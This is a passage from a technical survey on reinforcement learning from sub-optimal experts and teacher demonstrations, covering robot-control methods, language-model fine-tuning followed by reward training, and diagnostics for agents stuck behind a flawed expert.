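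Their 2022 paper replaces exact gradients with estimates from a critic. For the ordinary gradient, Zaki and colleagues guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, up to the critic's error, and v = 0.3 is already a stationary point. For the natural gradient, they guarantee performance relative to the best mixture, but only up to an error term that measures how badly one number per controller fits that controller's advantages in all states. No single number fits both −0.21 and 0.7, so the error term doesn't vanish here. The natural gradient can escape the trap when it also trains the learner, but when only v changes, it just rescales the slope, which is zero at v = 0.3, so v stays where it is.

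Using separate weights for each state avoids the problem. Zaki and colleagues point out that the controllers then work like ordinary actions, and that softmax policy gradient converges to the best controller in each state.

### Mixing only to collect experience

The expert can also take over some of the learner's steps without misleading the learner. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (Jeong, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) does this with Relative Entropy Q-learning (REQ). At the start of each episode, the program decides at random whether to mix the expert's actions with the learner's. In a mixed episode, the expert takes each step with a fixed probability. In the other episodes, either the expert or the learner acts throughout. An engineer sets the probability of mixing and the probability that the expert takes a step, so there is no trained weight that could collapse.

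Every step goes into a replay buffer, whoever took it. The agent learns Q-values for its own policy by adding the reward to the average Q-value of the actions that policy would take next. In the two-step task, the value of going on is then p2 rather than v·p2. Once p2 exceeds 0.6, going on looks better than stopping, even if the expert takes nine steps in ten. The expert's share of the steps now affects only how often the agent sees state 2.

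The agent's policy combines these Q-values with a second network, called the prior:

π(a|s) ∝ prior(a|s) · e^(Q(s, a)/η)

The prior learns to copy actions in the buffer whose Q-values are at least the policy's average Q-value. The program sets η in each state so that the policy doesn't move too far from the prior. For example, if the prior gives the right action a 10% probability and the right and wrong actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, then with η = 0.5 the policy picks the right action 45% of the time.

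REQ can also look up the action the expert would have taken in each stored state, and train the prior on it if it passes the same test. This is similar to the Q-filter and has the same weakness, because the false exit passes the test until p2 reaches 0.6.

Jeong and colleagues built their experts by hand from controllers that move a robot arm through a list of positions. Such a controller may not finish the task, but it can bring the hand to the right place, which makes it good at getting the learner to distant states. Their hardest task was stacking LEGO bricks with two simulated arms and human-like hands. They report that REQ outperformed several strong alternatives on manipulation tasks with sub-optimal experts.

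### Letting value estimates choose

Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL) decides in each state whether the clone or the learner acts, instead of giving them fixed shares. Both propose an action, a critic estimates the value of each, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate. IBRL also uses the clone's proposals when it updates those estimates. With an accurate critic, the agent takes the right action in state 2 whenever the learner proposes it, so the clone's wrong action there can't spoil a good attempt.

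But the critic starts out random, and its errors compound over a task. Suppose the clone's action is worth 0.6 and the learner's 0.2, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent then picks the worse action 29% of the time. If a task needs 20 of the clone's actions in a row, and the errors are independent from state to state, the agent completes the sequence about once in 840 episodes. It can therefore do far worse than the clone would alone.

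Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, saw this happen when they compared IBRL with their own method, Q2RL. Q2RL also picks between two proposals, but it starts by working out what the clone's actions are worth. It assumes that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Taking logarithms and averaging over the clone's actions then gives

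Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · [log π(a|s) + H(s)]

where π is the clone, H is the entropy (randomness) of its choice and V is its average return from that state, which the program measures by running the clone for some episodes. The program keeps a frozen copy of this estimate to score the clone's proposals. A trainable copy scores the learner's.

The table shows success rates. For the simulated tasks, these are averages over five runs at the end of training. For the real robot, they come from 20 trials with the best version of each agent that the researchers saved and tested during training. IBRL had demonstrations in its replay buffer in every task.

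| Task | Clone alone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, from images | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can, from exact positions | 60% | 54% | 85% |
| Move a can, from images | 45% | 3% | 73% |
| Fit a square nut, from exact positions | 58% | 94% | 81% |
| Insert a peg, real robot | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Assemble a pipe, real robot | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Fill a kit tray, real robot | 35% | 0% | 70% |

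The strangest result came from the can task with images, where IBRL succeeded in 12% of trials after 100,000 steps, 1% after 300,000 and 3% after 500,000. Following the clone at every step would have given 45%. Dodeja and colleagues note that IBRL's developers solved this task, and suspect that the developers' specialised image encoder made the difference. The encoder probably isn't the whole explanation, because IBRL lifted the cube perfectly with the standard encoder and was also slow to learn the can task without images.

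The Q2RL paper also attributes IBRL's problems to its use of a single, randomly initialised critic to score both proposals. In one experiment, Q2RL needed separate value estimates for the two proposals to perform well, but with them it did about as well when the learner's critic started out random. IBRL may therefore suffer more from lacking a stable estimate of the clone's value than from lacking a good starting point for the learner's. Q2RL also trains the learner with a cloning loss, but adding that loss to IBRL helped only a little when there were no demonstrations in the buffer.

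The buffer clearly matters, since without demonstrations in it IBRL succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the lifting, can and nut tasks, while Q2RL still reached between 63% and 100%. Task length probably matters too. Assembling the pipe takes about twice as many steps as inserting the peg, and filling the tray takes nearly twice as many again, which fits how errors compound. But IBRL outperformed Q2RL on the square nut, so the comparison doesn't show that a single critic always fails. Running IBRL with its original encoder on the can task would help separate the two explanations.

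The kit-tray task is a good test of gaps in demonstrations. The clone had learned with one part in each bin and succeeded 95% of the time there. With two parts in each bin, in new positions, its success rate fell to 35%. Q2RL tended to use the clone to move between the bins and the learner to grasp the parts.

Systematic errors are more worrying for Q2RL, because its formula gives an action a higher value when the clone is more confident in it. In the two-step task, a clone that stops 99% of the time has V = 0.6 and H = 0.056. With α = 1, as Dodeja and colleagues set it, the formula estimates the value of stopping at 0.65 and of going on at −3.95, though no outcome is worse than 0. The agent would reject the learner's proposal to go on without ever trying it. Their experiments don't show how well Q2RL works when there is a false action, because all their demonstrations were successful and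 their rewards were on a larger scale, which makes the confidence term matter less.

### Switching once from imitation to reward

Instead of choosing again and again, a program can follow the expert for a while and then drop it. LOKI, which Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, introduced, works like this:

1. Draw a number K at random between a minimum and a maximum.
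2. For K updates, let the learner act, ask the expert what it would do in each state the learner visits, and train the learner to match.
3. From then on, train the learner on reward alone.

This differs from pre-training on recordings because the expert also gives advice in states that only the learner reaches. The learner can train its value estimates on the same experience, so they are ready when reward training begins.

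K is random because imitation of this kind improves the policy on average over the updates but not at every update, so a fixed K might stop at a bad one. The probability of stopping at update n is proportional to n^d, which favours later policies without depending on the last. The experiments used d = 3. If K lies between 10 and 20, the program then stops at 20 with a probability of 19% and at 10 with a probability of only 2%.

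Cheng and colleagues prove that the expected return at the switch is close to the expert's, provided that the learner can represent something close to the expert's policy and the imitation loss is suitably convex. After the switch, LOKI performs almost as if policy gradient had started from the expert's policy. This guarantee can be weak. In the two-step task, the expert's policy is to stop in state 1 and choose wrongly in state 2. This is a local optimum, so policy gradient that starts there stays at 0.6, and LOKI can satisfy its guarantee without ever earning more than 0.6.

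In experiments, LOKI learned as fast as pure imitation at first and then matched an agent that started from a copy of the expert. On a two-legged walking task, imitation needed about 15 updates to reach the level TRPO reached after 100. But the expert was a TRPO agent whose training was stopped early. This almost guaranteed that TRPO could keep improving the expert's policy, so the tests suited LOKI well.

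They also tested SLOLS, which keeps the expert involved throughout. It averages the ordinary policy gradient with one that values each action by the reward the expert would get afterwards. This can make a good learner return to a wrong action. In the two-step task, continuing is worth 1 if a perfect learner acts next and 0 if the expert does, so with equal weights its average value is 0.5. Stopping is worth 0.6, so SLOLS trains a perfect learner to stop.

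SLOLS beat the expert on two simpler tasks, but did worse than TRPO without an expert on the hopping and walking tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the worse results to estimating the expert's value only from states the expert had visited.

### Choosing among several experts

The obvious ways to combine several experts all have flaws. One bad expert can make a fixed mixture perform badly. Multiplying the experts' action probabilities gives every action zero probability when two deterministic experts disagree. Picking the expert with the highest return isn't enough either. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example where two experts have equally mediocre returns but switching between them at the right moment is optimal.

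A better rule is to follow, in each state, the expert with the highest expected return from there. Starting from any state, this provably does at least as well as following any single expert, because the agent can always stay with its current expert and switches only when another's expected return is higher.

The rule fails when one expert is the best in every state, because the agent then copies that expert, including its mistakes. The rule can also fail when the experts are equally good at the start. Suppose two experts in the two-step task both stop in state 1, but in state 2 expert A would choose wrongly and expert B correctly. Each is worth 0.6 in state 1, so the agent stops no matter which one it follows.

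Looking one step ahead fixes this. Let f(s) be the highest value that any expert has in state s. The agent takes the action with the largest

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s)

where s′ is the next state. Stopping scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and going on scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because expert B would earn 1 from state 2. The agent goes on and earns 1, although both experts always stop. Without expert B, f is 0 in state 2 and going on scores −0.6. So one step of improvement can correct a false action only if some expert would do well after the right one. The one-step rule isn't better in every task, and Cheng and colleagues also describe one where following the best expert wins.

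The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, learns the experts' values. In each episode, the learner acts up to a random step, and then a randomly chosen expert finishes. The rewards the expert collects improve the estimate of its value in the state where it took over. The learner then trains to choose actions with a high A(s, a). Because the learner acts first, the experts don't take it to distant states, but their rewards help estimate the value of the states it reaches itself.

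Over N rounds of training, the learner's average return is

f(start) + Δ − ε − regret/N

where f(start) is the best expert's return, Δ is the gain from the one-step improvement in the states the learner visits, ε is the loss from a learner that can't represent the improved policy, and regret measures how slowly it learns. With experts A and B, this comes to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 once the last two terms vanish. The benchmark is the best expert plus one step of improvement, and the best possible policy may be much better than that. In the corridor with an expert that always walks left, stepping right from cell 1 only leads to turning back, so MAMBA would learn to leave by the left exit.

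Cheng and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks with several weak experts, MAMBA learned significantly faster than both a policy gradient method that used no expert and an earlier algorithm that imitated the best expert.

Two later methods build on MAMBA. MAPS actively chooses which expert to run instead of picking one at random, so it spends fewer episodes on experts that are unlikely to be useful in a given state. RPI adds the learner itself to the set of experts, which raises the benchmark as the learner improves. In the two-step task with expert A alone, f in state 2 becomes p2, and continuing scores higher than stopping once p2 exceeds 0.6. In the corridor, the learner can learn the route to the right exit backwards from the end, as with the Q-filter, but only if it visits cells 2 and 3 often enough.

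## Teacher examples in the training of language models

In language model training, the expert is often a stronger model, called the teacher, that writes worked solutions to problems, usually in maths. A student model first learns to imitate these solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers. The teacher's solutions may be wrong, or correct but unsuitable for the student, so this is the same problem as learning from a sub-optimal expert. It is easier to study here because a short program can insert mistakes into thousands of solutions.

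### How the parts correspond

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the problem plus what the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. A demonstration is a complete solution by the teacher, usually called a trace. The reward normally comes only at the end, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A false action is a token that makes a correct answer less likely than some other token would, such as a minus sign where the problem calls for addition.

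A trace with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of good actions, for example if it has one slip in fifty lines. A trace can also contain false actions and still end correctly if the writer notices the mistake and goes back. Committing to an answer too early is the closest match to the false exit in the two-step task.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same problem, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, only 7.7% of groups of eight responses contain a success. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can make that first success more likely.

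### Whether a better fine-tuned model ends up better

Many developers choose the fine-tuned model with the best test score and train it further with reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU hours. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

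Repeated data was one cause. Mistral Nemo 12B's score after fine-tuning kept rising over up to four passes through the same traces, but its final score stopped rising after two. For Qwen3 4B, more fine-tuning raised the first score substantially but lowered the final one. Training on the shortest traces also improved the fine-tuned model faster than training on a random selection, but the final model was significantly worse.

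The share of problems that the fine-tuned model solved at least once in 64 attempts predicted the final score better than the ordinary score did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78. For example, one model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the better ordinary score, 50% against 30%, but GRPO can't improve it, because every group of responses is either all correct or all wrong. The second will almost certainly solve each problem within 64 attempts, so it has successes to learn from on every problem.

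The most thorough test of flawed teacher examples is by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They took correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, inserted one of six kinds of error into the first or last equation, and used a program to carry the error through to the end. They varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100%, and in some sets they made only the reasoning or only the final answer wrong. Including a clean set, they made 361 versions of the data. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each version and then trained it with GRPO.

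As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, the average score after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption. Some of the errors were systematic, such as always swapping addition with subtraction, so the result isn't limited to random noise. After fine-tuning on the worst corrupted set, the student solved only 0.04% of problems, yet after GRPO every corrupted set scored no more than 1.83 points below the clean one. Sets with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer lowered the fine-tuned model's score the most. They may also be easy to recover from, since the student only has to learn to report its own result.

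Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores before and after GRPO. But nearly all the final scores were close together, so there was little variation to predict. Their result shows that this student could recover from bad examples, while the experiments by Kang and colleagues are better evidence on how to choose between fine-tuned models.

In other experiments, the model that was ahead after fine-tuning fell behind after reinforcement learning. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compares training a model for telecoms problems on traces from a single teacher with training it on a mixture from several. The single-teacher model scored higher on two tests after fine-tuning (72.0 and 59.0, against 68.0 and 42.0) but lower after 100 steps of reinforcement learning (65.2 and 72.9, against 75.0 and 75.0). The paper attributes the mixture's better final results to the variety of teachers,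 although the two sets of traces also differed in how closely they fitted the tasks. A model that does well after fine-tuning can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method whose models were strong and also gained more from reinforcement learning than those of an earlier method.

Researchers disagree about whether to fine-tune at all. In the OLMo experiments, GRPO without fine-tuning reached 35.0%, well below every fine-tuned version. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that more than 20 steps of fine-tuning substantially reduced what a model later gained from reward, and that training on reward alone worked best. That study fine-tuned on general instructions instead of maths, so the student may have lost variety without learning anything useful for the task. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026)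 also describes mixed results, including evidence that early fine-tuning checkpoints are better starting points than late ones.

A teacher's own score is also a poor predictor of how well its students will perform. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher scored 27.0 and produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best, at 22.8. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers on the same tasks and kept only their successful attempts. The teacher that solved the fewest tasks produced the best students. Both results concern fine-tuning without reinforcement learning afterwards. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) studied control-type tasks with reward. In a card maze, agents could reach the best performance with either of two teachers, even though one was much worse at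 the task. A teacher that acted at random did not help.

### Mixing teacher solutions with the student's own

A student model can't start learning from rewards on problems it never solves. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which deals with this by adding a teacher's solution to each GRPO group. For every problem, the student writes seven responses and the teacher supplies the eighth.

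LUFFY calculates a solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the student's attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the teacher's solution has an advantage of 7/8. If four succeed, its advantage is 3/8, the same as for each of the student's successes. If all seven succeed, it is zero. The teacher's influence therefore fades on each problem as the student gets better at it, without a schedule. A teacher solution with a wrong answer would never get a positive advantage, but a clumsy one that reached the right answer would get full credit.

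Because the student didn't write the teacher's tokens, the update also multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the student's probability for each token to the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, so the ratio is just the student's probability π. The logit of the teacher's token then rises at a rate of π(1 − π) times the advantage. That rate is very small for tokens the student rarely writes, which is the same problem that slows the escape from a confident clone. In their experiments, training mostly reinforced teacher tokens the student already favoured. The student's responses soon lost their variety, and its early lead over a model trained on reward alone disappeared.

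To correct this, LUFFY replaces the ratio π with π/(π + 0.1), which multiplies the rate by 0.1/(π + 0.1)². The table compares the resulting rates, before they are multiplied by the advantage, with those of ordinary cloning.

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Cloning | Mixed group, no reweighting | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
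| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Cloning makes its largest updates on tokens the student would almost never write, including any mistakes and quirks of the teacher, while LUFFY makes its largest updates on tokens that are unlikely but that the student might still write. LUFFY's reweighting speeds up the learning of rare tokens by at most a factor of ten, so the probability of a one-in-a-million token still hardly changes. Yan and colleagues also prove that the mixed update converges to a stationary point, but as with policy ensembles, that point need not be a good policy.

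The LUFFY paper reports that the fine-tuned student copied the teacher's long-winded style and did worse outside maths, which it calls "rigid imitation". In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. LUFFY beat both fine-tuning and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

A year later, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened the fine-tuned models in this comparison. The training program split each batch into parts to save memory, but one bug let only the first part's gradient reach the optimiser. A smaller bug weighted solutions of different lengths incorrectly. LUFFY ran on other software, so the main bug affected only its competitors. The table shows average scores before and after the correction.

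| Method | Six maths tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, original | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning, original | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward, original | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY, original | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, repeated by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |

With the bugs fixed, fine-tuning alone did better in maths than LUFFY, and adding reinforcement learning extended the lead. The supposed damage outside maths disappeared after reward training. However, the student did imitate the teacher to some extent. The fine-tuned student still scored below the original reward-only model on the non-maths tests, and reward training shortened its responses from about 5,000 tokens to about 3,700.

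Limozin and colleagues also compared four later methods that trained on the same data:

- ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training and uses teacher solutions for problems the student can't solve.
- SRFT adds the cloning and reward objectives together in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the student the start of a teacher's solution to finish, much like an expert that hands over control partway through an episode.
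- HPT clones the teacher when all the student's attempts fail and otherwise trains on reward.

SRFT was the best of these in maths, at 53.2, which is still below 57.0, but it was ahead on the other tests with 62.5. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on less maths. Fine-tuning followed by reward training reached 43.7 on five maths tests, while the best mixed method reached 21.5. After fine-tuning, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reward training. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never passed 30% in 500 steps. If the student can barely solve anything, it makes sense to learn from the teacher first, because the student writes seven of LUFFY's eight responses and nearly all of them would fail.

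These comparisons provide little evidence about bad teachers, because Yan and colleagues had removed every solution with a wrong answer. Mixing in teacher solutions might also still help a student that has already had proper fine-tuning, but none of the papers include a test of this.

Fine-tuning first can fail if the student cannot imitate the teacher at all. *BREAD* (2025) analyses a student that has to reach position K on a line by moving one step left or right at random. Its teacher makes larger jumps, which the student can't make, so fine-tuning doesn't help. A random walk needs roughly K² steps to cover a distance of K, so with K = 100 and a limit of 200 steps, the student would almost certainly fail 250,000 attempts in a row. BREAD starts the student near the end of the teacher's solution and gradually moves the starting point backwards.

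### Why wrong solutions can help

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why some models gain much more from reward than others. The experiments used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of similar size, both started with low scores, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama only 30%.

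Qwen already had habits that Llama mostly lacked, especially checking its results and backtracking from failed attempts. The researchers also studied setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that showed these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on those solutions before reward training. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions had wrong answers. When the example solutions were empty or replaced with placeholder text of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at about 30–35%, so the improvement didn't come from longer responses alone. When the examples showed all four habits, reward training strengthened backtracking and checking, which were useful in this game, and weakened the other two.

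A wrong solution with good habits still shows the student how to search for the right answer. The student copies the way of searching, and training with the reward corrects its answers. An expert in the corridor task who hesitates before finding the right exit helps for a similar reason.

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking directly. They wrote solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step, and then trained three small models with reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B. In Arc-1D, the model must find the rule that transforms a row of cells.

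| Backtracking in the examples | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| Low (1) | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Medium (2, or 5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| High (3, or 10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

On Countdown, examples with one deliberate mistake and its correction worked far better than perfect ones for all three models. On Arc-1D, the easiest task, perfect examples worked best. The zeros for Sudoku suggest unstable training, since two larger or different models did reasonably well with the same examples.

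Cai and colleagues also found that reward training could not repair the damage from one kind of bad example. They shuffled good solutions so that each problem came with the solution to a different one. On Countdown and Arc-1D, the reward rose only slightly in the first 60 to 80 updates, then stopped rising. They concluded that the student had learned false pairings that reward training "cannot unlearn". A student that ignores the problem almost never answers it correctly, so reward training has almost no successes to reinforce.

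This helps to explain a strange result from Misra and colleagues, who fine-tuned a student on eight short examples of wrong addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO it scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for a student that had learned from thousands of correct solutions. The wrong sums still used the numbers in the question, and eight examples are too few to teach the student much apart from the layout. Layout mattered because answers counted only if they followed a particular marker, and without fine-tuning the student often formatted its responses badly. Countdown seems to require more than the right layout, since empty solutions did not help Llama on that task.

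Some papers suggest that developers should stop filtering out wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that models learned long reasoning almost as well from 25,778 wrong solutions as from 22,222 correct ones. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models sometimes learned more from wrong solutions written by a model than from correct ones written by people. The paper's explanation is that the model's solutions were closer to what the student would write itself. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports 50.0% on a maths competition after training on all of its 1,000 solutions, and 43.3% after training on the 421 correct ones. But the larger set had more than twice as many examples, and the difference amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems. None of these results involves reward training afterwards.

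### Choosing among fixed policies

A student that has learned from several teachers may imitate one of them in some responses and another in others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* studies an idealised version, in which a component i with weight w_i writes the whole response and earns an average reward r_i. The components stay fixed, and only the weights change. The expected reward is then

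J = Σ w_i · r_i

which is linear in the weights. Moving weight from any other component to a better one always raises J, so there is no local optimum below the best component. The v² term that created the trap in the two-step task is missing here, because the draw happens once per response instead of at every step.

With softmax weights, as noted earlier, components that earn less than the highest reward lose all their weight in the end. If components 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, the logarithm of w₁/w₂ changes at the rate

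(w₁ − w₂)(r* − J)

so the one that started larger pulls further ahead for as long as J is below r*. Suppose three components earn 1, 1 and 0 and start with weights of 30%, 20% and 50%. By the time the third has dropped to 1%, the first has 82% and the second only 17%. A student could therefore end up imitating mainly the teacher that supplied more examples, even if another teacher's approach earns just as much reward.

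The paper tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. Reward training on the A questions made the model answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

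Another experiment shows how a policy's initial share of the examples affects the result of training. In the data, 80% of the examples came from a policy that refused questions labelled with years after 2024, 15% from one that refused those after 2025, and 5% from one that refused those after 2026. The second and third policies both answer questions labelled 2025, so they earn the same reward on them. After training on those questions, the model followed the second policy 81% of the time, so that policy's lead over the third grew from three to one in the data to more than four to one. The third policy would have been more useful because it also answers questions labelled 2026, but the training reward didn't depend on that.

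These mixtures are artificial because the model commits to a policy at the start, for example by outputting a name, whereas a real student could switch between teachers' approaches partway through a solution. The reward would then depend on products of weights again, and local optima could return. Still, *Echo Chamber* (Zhao and Pehlevan, 2025) reports a similar narrowing in models trained from scratch on mixtures of maths data. Reward training made one style of output dominant, and which style it was depended on the size of the model.

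### Where the parallel with control tasks fails

The ensemble in the two-step task gets stuck only if the expert is frozen and its weight rises during training. A fine-tuned student generates every token itself, and in LUFFY the teacher always supplies one response in eight, so neither method has a trained weight that could keep the student from contributing.

The student language model has also learned a great deal before it is trained on any demonstrations. OLMo had been trained on large amounts of text, including correct arithmetic, before Misra and colleagues trained it on wrong arithmetic, and GRPO could restore what it had learned earlier. A robot's policy usually starts with random parameters, so if every demonstration shows the left exit, the agent has no earlier tendency to go right that further training could restore.

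Mistakes are easier to undo in text than in control. A language model can correct a wrong line after writing it, but an agent that leaves by the wrong exit ends the episode, and a robot that drops an object may not be able to pick it up. Developers can also easily restart a language model from any point in a teacher's solution, as BREAD and Prefix-RFT do, whereas in control this requires a simulator that can reset to any state.

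The two settings are most alike when the student never earns the larger reward. Cai and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted response and 0.9 for a correct answer. On Sudoku, a student trained on reward alone stayed at 0.1 because it learned the format but never solved a puzzle. Like the agent that always takes the left exit, it collected a small, reliable reward and never experienced the larger one.

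## Finding out during training whether the agent is stuck

When a learning curve goes flat, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute. A few test episodes can show whether the expert is hindering the learner, and short extra runs can tell most of the other causes apart.

The curve should show the task's own reward, because an imitation bonus can hold the training objective steady while the agent gets worse at the task. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose training reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In Verma's runs, the training curves also lagged behind real improvement by 50 to 100 steps. The delay will differ in other systems, but a few flat steps are not good evidence that an agent is stuck.

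### Baselines and logs

Three baselines help interpret a flat return: an agent that trains without demonstrations, the expert acting alone, and the current learner with the expert switched off. The agent without demonstrations needs a full training run, so it should start at the same time as the main run. The other two need only test episodes.

If the learner alone gets a higher return than the ensemble, the expert is lowering the agent's return and should lose control. If an agent trained without demonstrations gets a higher return than the ensemble, the demonstrations are probably hurting more than they help. If that agent levels off at the same return as the ensemble, the task may be hard to explore. An ensemble that levels off at exactly the expert's return may just be copying the expert.

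In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) suggests comparing the best experience the agent has collected with what its policy now earns. A small gap means that the agent hasn't found anything better and needs to explore more, while a large gap means that it has found something better but failed to learn it. Across several algorithms and tasks, Berseth found that the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy. In a task with random rewards, though, a large gap may only mean that the best episode was lucky.

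Four logs are useful for an ensemble:

- The expert weight. If it rises while the return is flat, the learner is losing control. If it is falling, it may be worth waiting.
- The learner's entropy in individual states. An average over all states can hide a single decision that the learner has stopped exploring.
- How often the agent leaves the demonstrated states.
- The return after it leaves, along with who chose each action.

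Recording who chose each action matters because when the learner is right to depart from the expert's behavior, the expert's later actions can still ruin the result. Suppose a perfect learner controls each step of the two-step task with probability v = 0.25. After it goes on, the agent earns 0.25 on average, versus 0.6 for stopping, so going on looks like a mistake. But when the learner also controls the second step, the agent earns 1. These episodes make up about 6% of the total, and training produces them anyway.

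Logging where failed episodes end also helps. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a robot-arm policy four times on 200 demonstrations, and the four versions succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 trials. Most of the difference came from whether the arm started moving. It failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 trials respectively, and once it had started, the four versions did about equally well.

### Testing the two-step example

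The baselines may not show whether the agent is stuck if the learner still performs badly in the states that follow the expert's mistake. Two further tests are to start episodes after the suspected mistake, and to lower the expert's weight and continue training.

The table shows the results of both tests for three learners with v = 0.25. As before, p1 is the learner's chance of going on, and p2 is its chance of then choosing correctly. The final returns assume exact gradient updates made directly to the probabilities, with equal step sizes. "Practice" means the learner trains alone in state 2 until it always chooses correctly.

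| | Half-trained learner | Perfect learner | Learner that copied the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Ensemble's return now | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Learner alone, starting in state 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Learner alone, starting in state 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Final return with no change | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Final return after practice only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
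| Final return after lowering w to 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Final return after both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ensemble's current return is no guide to the learner's skill, since the perfect learner has the lowest one.

When episodes start in state 2, the expert must be off. Otherwise even a perfect learner would earn only 0.25 there, and stopping would look correct. There are three possible outcomes:

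- The learner earns more than 0.6 immediately. It already has the skill, and the expert is keeping it from using it.
- The learner starts below 0.6 but passes it with practice. It lacked experience in state 2. For the half-trained learner, the slope for p2 is 32 times as steep here as in the ensemble.
- The learner stays below 0.6. Then there is no evidence that stopping is a false action. The expert may be right, or the learner may be unable to learn state 2 for some other reason.

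Practice alone doesn't get any of the three learners unstuck, because going on isn't worthwhile for the ensemble as long as the expert keeps three quarters of the control.

If lowering the expert weight to 0.2 raises the return past 0.6, the expert's control was holding the agent back. This happens with the half-trained learner, whose return first dips from 0.54 to 0.52 and then climbs to 1. If the return stays near 0.6, the learner may have copied the expert's habit of stopping, which would show in its entropy in state 1. The weight may also still be too high, since the half-trained learner gets stuck again at w = 0.5. If the return falls and stays low, the learner probably can't yet do what the expert was doing.

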